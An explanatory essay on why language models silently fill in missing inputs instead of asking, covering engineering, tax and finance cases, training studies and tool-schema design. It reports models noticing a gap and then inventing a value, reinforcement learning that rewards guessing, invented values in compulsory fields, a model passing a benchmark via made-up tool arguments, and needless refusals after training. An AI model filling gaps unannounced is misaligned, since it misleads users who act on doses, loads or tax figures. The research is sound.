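Kiers's *A Forensic Analysis of LLM Math Errors* reviews a detailed transcript of four conversations with ChatGPT from the spring of 2023 about steel poles for a backyard obstacle course at a children's party. The poles bent almost as soon as the children used them.

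Some of ChatGPT's mistakes were plain errors in mechanics. It gave four different values, from 0.00378 to 0.543 in⁴, for the second moment of area of a 1.5-inch pipe, a measure of how well the cross-section resists bending. The correct value is 0.31 in⁴. For a larger pipe, it used the wall thickness, 0.203 inches, where the formula needs the outer radius, 1.44 inches. This made the pipe seem seven times stronger and helped produce an answer of 51,857 lb. When Kiers objected that 43 lb sounded too low for the smaller pipe, ChatGPT switched to a formula for columns that carry a load from above and answered 3,203 lb, although the pole was being pulled sideways.

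ChatGPT also did not ask how firmly the ground would hold the base, whether anyone would swing from the pole, or what Kiers meant by "breaking". Kiers meant the point at which the pole stops working, but ChatGPT took it to mean the point at which the steel snaps and gave figures above 2,500 lb. In the same conversations, it estimated that the pole would bend permanently at about 70 to 100 lb.

A current model would probably avoid the formula errors, but it could still make the same assumptions. By Kiers's calculation, a 7-foot pole on a perfectly rigid base should take a steady sideways pull of 140 to 194 lb, depending on the steel. Swinging can multiply the load by 1.5 to 2, so a child who pulls with 80 lb could put 160 lb on the pole, enough to bend one made of the weaker steel. An answer of "140 lb" would therefore be dangerous for a rope swing, even though it is correct for a steady pull.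 The rigidity of the base has less effect on how much load the steel can take, but if the base shifts, the pole leans further and may work loose.

Kiers thinks the low answers of 43 and 99 lb were about right for real backyard conditions. That may give ChatGPT too much credit, because it never had the right second moment of area and probably came close by luck. Guy wires now hold the poles up, and Kiers accepts part of the blame, having rejected the low figures until a higher one appeared and ignored the repeated advice to consult an engineer.

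### Unexplained loads in safety reports

Professional engineers also work with assumptions that nobody has written down. The Institution of Structural Engineers, a UK-based professional body, reviewed more than 900 reports made to CROSS (Confidential Reporting on Structural Safety), a scheme through which engineers can report safety concerns. According to Lockhart (2026), in *Digital reflections*, 43% of the reports involved a digital process. Calculation errors accounted for 22% of all reports, errors in building models for 13% and misuse of monitoring for 8%. Lockhart adds that the calculation errors often involved assumptions and inconsistent calculations.

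The review's percentages suggest that software was producing results that looked reliable from poor inputs well before engineers had chatbots. The review doesn't single out AI, and its percentages don't show how often calculations go wrong, because people choose what to report.

CROSS's *Structural designs carried out by non engineer* describes a home extension that an engineer took over from an architectural designer, who had sized the beams with commercial software. The calculations did not explain where the loads came from, so the engineer could not check them. Some steel beams were four times heavier than necessary, which made them more dangerous to install, though the design wasn't obviously unsafe. The designer may have assumed too heavy a load or made some other mistake, but the engineer could not tell which from the paperwork.

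### What engineers' bodies advise, and what still holds

The note on language models that accompanies IStructE's *Calculation models* tells engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced, overconfident junior who is "unlikely to ask for help". They should first tell it the country, the type of structure and the materials, and for a historic building, its age and the reason for the alteration. They should have it work one step at a time, cite the clause of the design standard for each formula, and define every input and output.

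The opening details establish which code applies, but not the use of the room, the supports or the ground. Asking the assistant for definitions brings out what it has assumed about these. An engineer who knows that the room will be a gym can see the mistake if the reply lists "imposed load: 1.5 kN/m²", but has to work backwards to find the assumed load if the reply gives only a beam size.

The note's advice that engineers instruct the model not to do the calculation is out of date, because some models now solve hard mechanics problems without tools. The only support given for that advice is ChatGPT's own description of its reliability, generated with GPT-4 in June 2025. Checking that the formulas and clauses exist is still worthwhile, because a correct calculation based on the wrong clause gives the wrong result.

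The Institution warns against using a model as an independent checker, but a model can now be a useful second reader of a calculation. In Yang and Wang's tests, 12 of the 13 models found at least 19 of 21 wrong steps in worked solutions. Opus 4.8 found all 21, but rejected only 6 of 20 flawed problems when given no warning. A model may therefore check every line of a calculation and still accept a wrong load at the top of the page. It also can't account for the room's planned use as a gym if nobody has mentioned it.

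For the stricter categories of check on UK roads and bridges, the Institution also says that the designer must record which model helped with the design, and that the checker must not use that model or any tool built on it. This is still good advice because two copies of a model are likely to replace a missing input with the same default.

*Calculation models* (Lockhart, 2026), IStructE's full guide, was published in May and covers hand calculations, computer analysis and automated design. It warns that engineering usually fails "when assumptions go unexamined", and lists default software settings among the hidden dangers. On the guide's check certificate, a named checker signs to confirm that the data is "accurate, complete, and appropriate", which directly covers missing inputs.

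IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* recommends that a senior engineer review any design an AI produces, and notes that many countries require "competent persons" to carry out design work. It also suggests retiring a tool built for the first generation of Eurocodes when the second takes effect, because the tool would otherwise keep defaulting to an outdated code.

In July 2026, Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, issued *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, by Cortis, Edman and colleagues. The note lists "sensitivity to incomplete inputs" as a common weakness of AI systems and sets three levels of control. Tidying text needs only a basic review, and preliminary analysis needs a competent engineer to compare it with known data. Anything that influences a design decision needs formal verification, independent review and a clear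 trail back to the source data and assumptions. By that standard, a beam size from a chatbot needs the highest level of control once somebody intends to build with it.

In a case study from a class of non-engineers at Dublin City University, students had trouble seeing that the first wording of a question mattered, and preferred to refine it after they had an answer. This habit makes omissions more likely. If the assistant bases its answer on a typical load, the user has no reason to refine the question.

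### Tax, mortgages and pensions

In the survey for *AI Financial Advice* (2026), 48% of respondents had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months, most often about saving and investing. These users are unlikely to know every fact needed for their calculations.

Filing status is one such fact in a US tax calculation. On an income of $47,900 in 2024, with the standard deduction and no credits, the tax is $2,792 for a head of household, a status for some unmarried people who support a child or relative. It is about $3,770 for a single person and about $1,870 for a married couple filing jointly. An assistant that assumed "single" would overstate a head of household's tax by nearly $1,000, and one that assumed "married" would understate it by about as much.

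The easiest input to omit from a mortgage calculation is how long the rate lasts. The earlier loan of 300,000 costs about 1,584 a month at 4%. If that rate is fixed for two years and then rises to 7%, the payment becomes about 2,080. Leaving out fees makes deals with low rates look better than they are. On the same loan, a rate 0.2 percentage points lower saves about 1,200 in interest over two years, so it isn't worth a fee of 1,500.

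The effect of leaving out a small charge grows over the life of a pension. A fund of 100,000 that earns 5% a year reaches about 432,000 after 30 years, but only about 320,000 with an annual charge of 1%. Compounding matters most for high-interest debt. A credit card that charges 2% a month costs 26.8% a year, not the 24% found by multiplying by 12. In all of these cases except filing status, the convenient assumption makes the product look better than it is.

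### Which financial tests remove an input

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), the best-known tax benchmark, gave four models all the information for 51 fairly simple US returns, so it does not test how they handle missing inputs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of the returns exactly right, and 52% if each line could be off by up to $5. Many of the small errors arose because the models calculated tax from percentage brackets when the official instructions require a lookup table. Those models are well over a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform. The benchmark also starts after someone has collected every document and entered every fact, and most omissions happen before then.

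*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) measures what a system's errors on 100 tax cases would cost, including penalties, and lets the system pass a case to a human expert. An understatement counts as substantial if it exceeds $5,000 or 10% of the tax owed, whichever is larger. Pricing errors is a good way to decide when a doubtful answer should go to a person, but the paper doesn't measure how a system responds when the taxpayer leaves out a fact.

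*RealFin* (2026) takes questions on accounting and tax law, removes conditions that the answer depends on, and checks whether models notice. They often answered anyway, especially in Chinese, where the terminology can hide the gap. Models specialised in finance guessed less but still had difficulty naming what was missing. Models built for reasoning were better at detecting a missing condition, but sometimes reported one when nothing was missing. Like ClinDet-Bench, RealFin is multiple-choice, so the models could not ask for the missing information.

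A test by Which?, a UK consumer organisation, is closer to ordinary use. In *Can AI replace financial advice?*, Rowe interviews Josh Wilson, who put 15 common money questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Copilot and Perplexity. Experts scored the answers, and overall marks ranged from 60% to 68%. Two of the questions lacked an important input, and the chatbots handled them very differently.

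When Wilson asked how much he could borrow for a house, most of the tools gave general information and then asked about his income and deposit. When he asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions and deliberately didn't say that he was in the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini gave US rules, telling him that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. UK insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who followed the answer could fail to declare an illness.

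The difference between the mortgage and insurance answers is plausible. Nobody can calculate a mortgage without an income, so the missing input is obvious. An answer about insurance reads well even if no country was given, and the model may assume one without detecting that it has. But the comparison is based on one question of each type, asked once of each tool, and the companies told Which? that they could not reproduce the responses.

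An earlier test by Which? is sometimes relevant to the same worry, but it measures how assistants handle a wrong input rather than a missing one. Researchers asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", when the allowance for these tax-free accounts is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the figure, which they could have corrected from public information. For the same investigation, Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults and found that about one in six of those who use AI to search the web often or always rely on it for financial advice.

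When giving investment advice, a model may also have an input and hardly use it, in which case asking the client more questions won't help. According to *One Size Fits None* (2026), standards for suitable advice require an adviser to consider both a client's willingness to take risk and their capacity for it, which depends on income, time horizon and the need for ready cash. The models based their recommendations mostly on clients' stated willingness to take risk.

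Asking clients a question helped when their stated risk tolerance was unreliable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examined how far models' advice moves when that stated tolerance varies. When models advised at once, the unwanted swing averaged 41.9 points for clients under 40. When these clients were first asked about their current willingness to take risk and replied, the swing fell to 2.5 points. The models still responded to real changes. After a confirmed change, advice failed to move in the right direction for 2% of households with the question and 4% without it.

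### Stated assumptions in the two fields

Engineers routinely write their assumptions on calculation sheets, such as "imposed load 1.5 kN/m², domestic use", where a second engineer can compare them with the drawings. AI tools can keep the same kind of record. The design agent in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) can run with instructions to mark each value as stated in the brief, derived from it, or assumed. In one version, it may ask the user only about values it has marked as assumed, and must offer two to four specific readings to choose from.

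Financial advisers have less freedom to assume missing information. A long-standing rule of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, bars a firm from making a personal recommendation if it lacks the information to judge whether the advice is suitable, so the firm must ask or abstain. A general chatbot is not such a firm, and its users can't count on the same protection. The regulator's Mills Review looked at AI in personal finance. Wilson told Rowe that the regulator wants to bring these uses within its powers. Wilson would like it to say where guidance ends and advice begins, and whether people can claim compensation for bad answers.

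Tax leaves little room for assumptions either, because a return has a box for each amount but no place to note that the figures assume the client is single. A pension forecast has to assume a rate of growth, because nobody knows what a fund will earn over the next 30 years, and a good forecast states that rate. But the client knows or can look up their country, filing status and charges, so an assistant has little excuse for assuming those.

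An engineer who designs a foundation before anyone has dug a trial pit has to assume how much pressure the ground can bear. The engineer can state that value on the drawing and require a test before the builders pour the concrete. A household that acts on a chatbot's tax or pension figure usually has no such check on the assumptions before it commits money.

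## Why models answer instead of asking, and what training changes

Models fill in missing inputs in clinical, engineering and financial questions alike, so the habit probably comes from how developers train them rather than from any one subject. The best-supported explanation is reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards the replies that score well. If every problem has an answer, the program never rewards the model for asking for more information.

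### How the reward works against asking

In a typical round of this training, the model writes several solutions to one maths problem. A checker compares each final answer with the answer key and scores it 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise. The training software then adjusts the model to make solutions like those that scored 1 more likely.

Suppose a model in training gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I need more information". If its best guess at a hard problem has a one in ten chance of being right, guessing gets an average reward of 0.1, so it is better than asking. This scoring is fair when every problem is complete, because a model that asks for more information has overlooked something. But the model then never trains on problems with missing information, so it doesn't learn to treat them differently. When a user asks for a dose and leaves out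 the weight, the model produces a number, as it was rewarded for doing in training.

Tong and colleagues measured the change with a benchmark of 274 problems that each lack something needed for a unique answer. In one, a contestant answers all ten questions in a maths contest and scores 29. The original problem gave 5 points for a right answer and deducted 2 for a wrong one, so the contestant got seven right, but the benchmark version leaves out those point values. A grading model gives each reply 0 if it fills the gap without saying so, 25 if it states an assumption, 50 if it abstains, 75 if it gives a conditional answer and 100 if it asks a clarifying question. The behaviour score is the average of these grades.

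After ordinary reinforcement learning, the behaviour score of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, fell from 22.81 to 8.66, and that of the larger Qwen3-14B fell from 29.20 to 5.29. Over the same training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 83.69% to 93.85%.

Part of that drop may have occurred because both Qwen models lost some of what they had learned when the researchers tuned them earlier on their own synthetic data. Llama 3.1-8B had no such earlier tuning, and its score rose from 3.28 to 6.18. Even at that higher score, at least three-quarters of its replies must have been silent fills.

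Qwen3-8B also kept more of its ability to recognise a gap than the behaviour score suggests. On another set of unanswerable maths problems, the researchers told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The ordinarily trained model then refused 74% of the problems, about the same as before training. Without that instruction, at most 18% of its replies were abstentions, conditional answers or clarifying questions. Training seems to have changed this model's default behaviour but not its underlying ability.

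However, inviting a model to refuse doesn't always stop it from answering unanswerable questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems and put the same invitation to refuse after every question. All four still refused fewer unanswerable problems after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8% on one set of these problems.

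Training before reinforcement learning can also make models less likely to abstain when a detail is missing. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. They count asking a clarifying question as abstention. In their opening example, a dog needs 5 mg/kg of prednisone, and its owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. But in one family of models, abstention on questions with a missing detail had already dropped sharply at an earlier stage, when the models learned to imitate sample answers. The researchers suggest that the samples contained too few such questions.

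Training on another model's replies can also make a model more likely to answer instead of abstaining. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, trained a small Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to unsolvable formulas, and it abstained less often afterwards. Training in reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce abstention, however. In the same study, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 55.7% of school maths problems with a number removed, slightly more than any of the five non-reasoning models.

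### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 16.5% of those school problems, though on 95.5% of them it voiced doubt that the problem could be solved. The doubt came at about the second step on average, yet the replies were more than twice as long as those to complete problems. A reply counted even if it voiced doubt only once, so 95.5% may overstate how clearly the model had recognised the gap.

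Other researchers soon found the same pattern. Kirichenko and colleagues saw models express uncertainty in their reasoning and then give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) extends the finding to ambiguous questions. Models could often identify these questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them. When simply asked the questions, they typically answered more than 95% of the time and seldom asked for clarification, though Claude models asked more often than others.

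The reward explains why a model can notice that an input is missing and still not ask for it. The checker grades only the final answer, so a model isn't penalized for writing "the weight is not given" in its working, provided that a number follows. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Pause or Fabricate?* that models often write phrases like "we need to know", soon move on to "let us assume", and build the rest of the solution on the invented value.

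*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two rates for incomplete questions. The detection rate is the share on which the model identifies missing information in its written reasoning. The abstention rate is the share on which it declines to commit to an answer in its final reply. For the Qwen3-30B model tested, the detection rate was 52.9% and the abstention rate was 21.1%.

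After plain reinforcement learning (the paper's term), the model abstained on 63.6%. Its detection rate is 77.8% in the paper's account of the problem but 69.4% in the results tables, so the remaining gap between detection and abstention is either 14 or 6 points. For the other model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the two rates after training were 64.7% and 52.7%, a gap of 12 points.

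Unlike ordinary training, this "plain" training already rewards the model for abstaining on incomplete questions. The figures therefore show how much of the gap remains when a developer starts to reward abstention, but not how ordinary training creates it.

### Adding problems that have no answer

The simplest fix is to include unanswerable problems in training and reward "I don't know" only on those. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 85% of the problems in one unanswerable set, compared with 8% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed when 10% of the problems were replaced and needed 30%.

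The training also had an effect outside maths. The same 7-billion-parameter model refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. But the study's answerable questions were all mathematical, so the model may also have begun to refuse factual questions it could have answered.

### Judge-Then-Solve

Judge-Then-Solve, a method from Gu and colleagues, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model lists what is given and what is asked for, checks whether the information is sufficient, and writes "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it writes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning and tell the user what is missing. In one example, Jenny gives away a third and a quarter of a pizza, eats two slices, and wants to know how many are left. The model writes that the original number of slices is missing, then stops.

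The model first learns the format from 1,091 worked examples. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it earns 1 point for keeping to the format and 1 if its reply agrees with its ruling. If it meets both conditions, it also gets a task score of 1, 0 or −1. The totals for a correctly formatted reply are:

| Question | Ruling | Reply | Task score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Unanswerable | Abstains | 1 | 3 |
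| Incomplete | Answerable | Gives an answer | 0 | About 2 |
| Incomplete | Unanswerable | Gives an answer anyway | None | About 1 |
| Complete | Answerable | Right answer | 1 | 3 |
| Complete | Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 | About 2 |
| Complete | Unanswerable | Abstains | −1 | About 1 |

Four totals are approximate because the reward includes a small length term, at most 0.1 either way, when the model fails. This term favours short replies to incomplete questions and long replies to complete ones. The model earns less for noticing a gap and answering anyway than for not noticing it. A needless abstention also earns less than a wrong answer, so the model can't do well by refusing everything.

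The next table compares the trained models with the original models, with models given the plain training, and with the original models when prompted to check for missing information first. All figures are percentages.

| Method | DeepSeek: noticed | DeepSeek: abstained | DeepSeek: right on complete questions | Qwen: noticed | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: right on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
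| Original model | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| Prompt only | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| Plain training | 64.7 | 52.7 | 90.3 | 69.4 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

With Judge-Then-Solve, both models almost always abstained when they noticed that information was missing. The method did less to help them notice. The Qwen model noticed missing information no more often than it did with the prompt, and it still answered more than a quarter of the incomplete questions, nearly always because it hadn't noticed that anything was missing. On abstention, the prompt alone did at least as well as the plain training.

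Judge-Then-Solve also caused some needless refusals. After training, the DeepSeek model declined about 8% of complete questions and the Qwen model about 5%, while the original models declined none. The Qwen model refused 23% of complete questions after training on the worked examples alone, before reinforcement learning lowered the rate. The researchers ran each training setup only once, so another run could give somewhat different figures.

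### Ask-Condition-Abstain

Judge-Then-Solve teaches a model to stop, but a user with a sick child needs more than that. Tong and colleagues' method, Ask-Condition-Abstain, gives each of the five responses its own reward:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 1.0 |
| Conditional answer | 0.6 |
| Abstention | 0.3 |
| Stated assumption | −0.3 |
| Silent fill | −1.0 |

To make practice problems, a language model breaks a complete problem into its conditions and draws a graph of how the solution depends on them. It then removes one condition that the solution needs, or makes it vague, and rewrites the problem to read naturally. An automatic filter discards problems that can still be solved. About 30% of the training problems were incomplete in this way. For the complete ones, the model being trained earned a reward for the right answer.

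The results for Qwen3-8B include a comparison model that earned a reward only for "I don't know" on incomplete problems. MATH-500 and AIME 2024 are sets of harder maths problems. The last three columns are percentages.

| Training | Behaviour score | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.81 | 83.69 | 75.20 | 37.08 |
| Ordinary | 8.66 | 93.85 | 93.40 | 64.58 |
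| Reward for "I don't know" | 48.72 | 88.02 | 92.40 | 63.33 |
| Ask-Condition-Abstain | 51.73 | 91.50 | 92.60 | 64.16 |

The method lowered scores by 2.35 points on school maths and by less than 1 point on the harder sets. On AIME, the difference was about one answer in 240. On Qwen3-14B, the drop on school maths was larger, at 4.24 points. The drop also depends on the mix of training problems. In shorter training runs, increasing the share of incomplete problems from 10% to 50% raised the behaviour score from 28.28 to 53.19 but reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 92.49% to 82.10%.

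After training, Qwen3-8B had a behaviour score of 51.73, only slightly above the 50 that a model would get by abstaining on every problem. It learned to ask questions and give conditional answers, but it must also have kept giving replies that scored below 50, or its average would have been higher. Qwen3-14B reached 57.20. Abstention appeared early in training and the more useful responses increased slowly, so asking well is evidently harder to learn than refusing.

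The method also gives no reply to the model's question, so the model never practises using the missing value. In Qiu and colleagues' training, if the model says that information is missing, the training program supplies the value and then rewards a correct solution. Asking counts for 30% of the reward and solving for 70%, but the asking share halves with each turn the model wastes before asking. The model loses points for asking about a complete problem.

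On school problems with a number removed, this raised the share of gaps that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 detected from 28.0% to 88.0%, and the share of problems it eventually solved from 20.6% to 73.5%. Accuracy on complete GSM8K problems rose from 77.1% to 83.7%, but half of the practice problems were complete, so some of the gain may come from extra practice. The smallest Qwen2.5 model also got better at stopping when the simulated user couldn't help. With replies such as "I don't know", its success rate rose from 62.5% to 86.7%.

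### Should a stated assumption lose marks?

Tong and colleagues chose their five values to express an order of preference and did not derive them from the harm each response causes. Other researchers rank the responses differently. In Gu and colleagues' training, the judge counts a formula with variables as a failure to abstain, so "15 mg for each kilogram" would earn nothing extra there, whereas it would earn 0.6 under Tong and colleagues' values. The most debatable value is the −0.3 for a stated assumption, which ranks that response below a bare refusal.

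For a drug dose, that seems right, because a parent can supply the weight and may overlook the assumption. The penalty also discourages the "let us assume" habit.

Labels on assumptions don't reliably show a reader which ones to worry about. In one setup of the engineering design agent in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, the agent noted an assumption in 5 of 6 wrong specifications but also in 19 of 41 right ones. A reviewer who checked every specification with such a note would have found five errors in 24 checks, which is better than checking at random, but the sample is tiny. When the agent had to tag the source of each value, the tags marked every wrong specification but also most of the right ones.

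Preliminary design is different, because often nobody knows the missing value yet. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) lists four conditions for a good clarifying question:

- A direct answer would have been wrong.
- The question is relevant and the user can answer it.
- The model can't give the right answer without the user's reply.
- The model knows enough to answer once it has the reply.

A question about a child's weight usually meets all four, but one about ground that nobody has tested yet fails the second. Under Tong's values, the question about the ground would still earn 1.0, while stating an assumed soil strength would lose 0.3, even though it lets the engineer continue working.

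A conditional answer avoids the problem when only one input is missing, since the assistant can list foundation sizes for several kinds of soil. It becomes impractical when the building's use, the ground, the wind and the supports are all unspecified. Three options for each would give 81 combinations, and an engineer who wants a first estimate would prefer one set of stated assumptions.

Tong's reward also doesn't account for the time that questions take. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), by contrast, a model must identify which object a user means and loses 0.1 for each question it asks.

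The ranking therefore suits drug doses and tax returns. For a preliminary design, a stated assumption should rank above abstention if an engineer will check it before construction. Tong's team used the same five values for every problem, so their results can't show whether a model could learn to switch between the two.

Letting the model decide which of its assumptions to ask about is a risky compromise. The design agent was allowed to ask about the values it had tagged as assumed, but it didn't. Limiting its questions to tagged values stopped needless questions about complete briefs but also lost three correct outcomes. The researchers suggest requiring the agent, before it releases a result, to resolve every assumption that could change the design. They haven't tested this rule, and they warn that compulsory questions could add friction without improving the specification.

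### How far these results carry

These teams trained models with between 0.6 and 30 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Before any such training, GPT-5 scored 20.07 on Tong's benchmark, the best of the nine models compared. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 did well on Yang and Wang's flawed engineering problems, but we can't tell from the training studies whether the developers of these newer models used similar methods.

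Most of the practice problems were mathematical, and missing information is relatively easy to notice in a maths problem. *A Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs' Ability to Request Missing Information* (Shen, 2025) gives the example of a function that rises by 3 whenever x rises by 2 and equals 4 at x = 2, so it equals 10 at x = 6. Without the first rule, the value at x = 6 can't be calculated from the value at x = 2. A missing input is harder to notice in a request for a dose, because the request seldom includes the formula.

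The practice sets also leave out problems that can be answered despite a missing input. Fan's, Tong's and Qiu's teams all removed a condition from problems, then discarded any that still had an answer. A model trained on such a set sees only complete problems and unanswerable ones, so it could learn to ask whenever something is missing, even when the remaining information determines the decision. GPT-5.2 made this mistake with the newborn's Apgar score.

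Language models did most of the grading and usually agreed with people. Human graders agreed with the judge on about 98% of a sample of GPT-5's replies to Tong's benchmark, and on about 96% in Gu's study. The judge for *AbstentionBench* was weaker, at 88%. Agreement on the labels doesn't show that the ranking is right. Tong's team used the same ranking to train and score the model, so a higher score partly means the model learned what its trainers preferred.

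OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.5, a published account of how it tested the model, that GPT-5.5 "asks for less guidance" than earlier models, according to a summary on the website 4o4-ai. This could mean that the model asks fewer needless questions, which would be an advantage, or that it more often fills in missing inputs without telling the user, which would be dangerous. In the hospital-reporting test by Han and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5 to ask when a fact was missing, which supports the first interpretation for that task.

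## Building a calculator that cannot run on an invented input

A hospital or an engineering firm usually can't retrain the model behind its assistant, but it can change the calculator that the model calls. If the schema makes every necessary input compulsory, no call goes through without a weight, but the model may make up a number to fill the field.

### Why a compulsory field invites a guess

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models a social-media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, and asked how people were reacting. The only honest answer was that there was no evidence. The models answered in prose, in a form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, or in a form with required fields and no such option. The table shows how often they invented a reaction, in percent.

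| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with compulsory fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100 | 60–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5's results are the clearest evidence that the form itself can cause the invention. The model made up a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in every trial when the fields were compulsory. Telling it not to infer sentiment made no difference when it had to fill in the form. The open-weight models are weaker evidence, because most of them invented reactions in prose too. Haiku and Opus had low rates in the last column mainly because they refused in prose, which ordinary software would treat as a crash.

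The single-author study tested fields for moods and opinions, so it doesn't show how often a model would invent a weight, but one result suggests that number fields are risky. When GPT-5.5 was given a support ticket for a call that nobody had transcribed, it picked a mood for the customer from the compulsory list in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation from the customer, because it could write "no quote available" in that text field, which it couldn't do in a field that accepts only a number.

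Some systems go further and, as the model writes, block any output that doesn't fit the schema. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) points out that this guarantees a correctly formatted call but can't determine which permitted value is right.

Tests with ordinary tools show the same failure. For When2Call, Ross and colleagues removed a required argument from 1,062 requests and measured which of four prewritten replies each model assigned the highest probability. For Llama 3.1 70B, that reply was the tool call in 1,009 cases and a follow-up question in 44. For Qwen 2.5 72B, it was the tool call in 365 and the question in 684. Both models date from 2024, and current ones do better, but the study also found a drawback to caution that still matters. After an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on examples of when not to call a tool, its calls with a missing argument fell from 738 to 259,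 but its needless questions and refusals on 1,295 complete requests rose from 27 to 286.

A newer test lets the conversation continue after the mistake. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 conversations from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls. In each one, the user leaves out a required argument and supplies it a turn later. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model asked a question at any point, and the share that the benchmark's own grader passed.

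| Model | Asked (%) | Passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5 | 41.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.5 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 41.5 |
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5 | 74.5 |

xLAM-2-70b, a model specialised for tool calls, asked for missing values least often in this table and passed most often. It could call the tool with a made-up value, receive the real one a turn later and still finish in the right state. It could pass this way because the grader compares states and does not check the turn in which the model should have asked. A team that chose its model by leaderboard score could therefore pick one that hardly ever asks. In a hospital, a nurse may already have acted on the answer based on the made-up value by the time the real one arrives.

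The figures for how often each model asked questions are approximate, because software searched for typical phrases and counted any question, whatever it was about. But the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 is far too large to be noise. The difference went the other way in the hospital-reporting test by Han and colleagues, where GPT-5.5 asked more often than GPT-5. Developers therefore need to test a model with their own calculator and repeat the test after every upgrade.

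### Giving the model something honest to do

A calculator should have no default values for facts about the patient, the building or the loan. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2% a year. The assistant asks for the deposit and the term, learns that they are $8,000 and 60 months, and only then calls the calculator. The payment comes to about $512. If the schema had set the deposit to zero by default, the assistant could have asked for the term alone and answered $664. Constants that are part of the formula, such as the 72 in Cockcroft-Gault, can stay in the code.

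Without defaults, more calls arrive with a value missing, and the model is pushed to fill it in, as it was by Usman's compulsory form. Every argument therefore needs an explicit "unknown" option, and yes/no findings need three options, "present", "absent" and "unknown". Adding "unknown" has almost no downside, but models differ in whether they use it. GPT-5.5 used it every time, while Sonnet 4.6 used it in only 10% of trials. Usman also tested five open-weight models with software that enforced the format and allowed "insufficient evidence". In about 200 trials, they never used that option in any of the three fields where it would have prevented an invented answer. Developers should offer "unknown" but assume that some models will rarely or never use it.

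The model also needs a way to ask the user for a missing input. A separate tool can take the name of the missing argument and show the user a question. This matters most when the developer forces the model to use a tool, through the "tool_choice" setting described in Anthropic's guide. If the calculator were the only tool, the model would have to call it even with an input missing, but the question tool lets it ask instead. The question tool also leaves a record of each question and answer.

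Asking for a missing input is useful only if someone is there to answer. Software that checks a thousand prescriptions overnight should instead put the incomplete ones on a list for the pharmacist. *FinToolSyn* (2026), a dataset for financial assistants, treats a question as the right response to incomplete instructions, and both blind execution and outright refusal as worse. For an unattended system, the best available substitute for a question is a refusal that names the missing input.

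### Tracing each value to its source

A grounding check can catch an invented weight that the model has marked as known, which the measures above cannot. It tests whether each argument can be traced to the user's words or the record. In Vera Zúñiga's version, the model has to copy the shortest exact passage that supports each value, and code then searches the note for that passage. If the passage isn't there, the code marks the value as unknown. A model that assumed a weight of 70 kg would have no supporting passage to copy. The code should also check that the number appears in the passage, because otherwise the model could cite "80-year-old woman" as its source for 70 kg.

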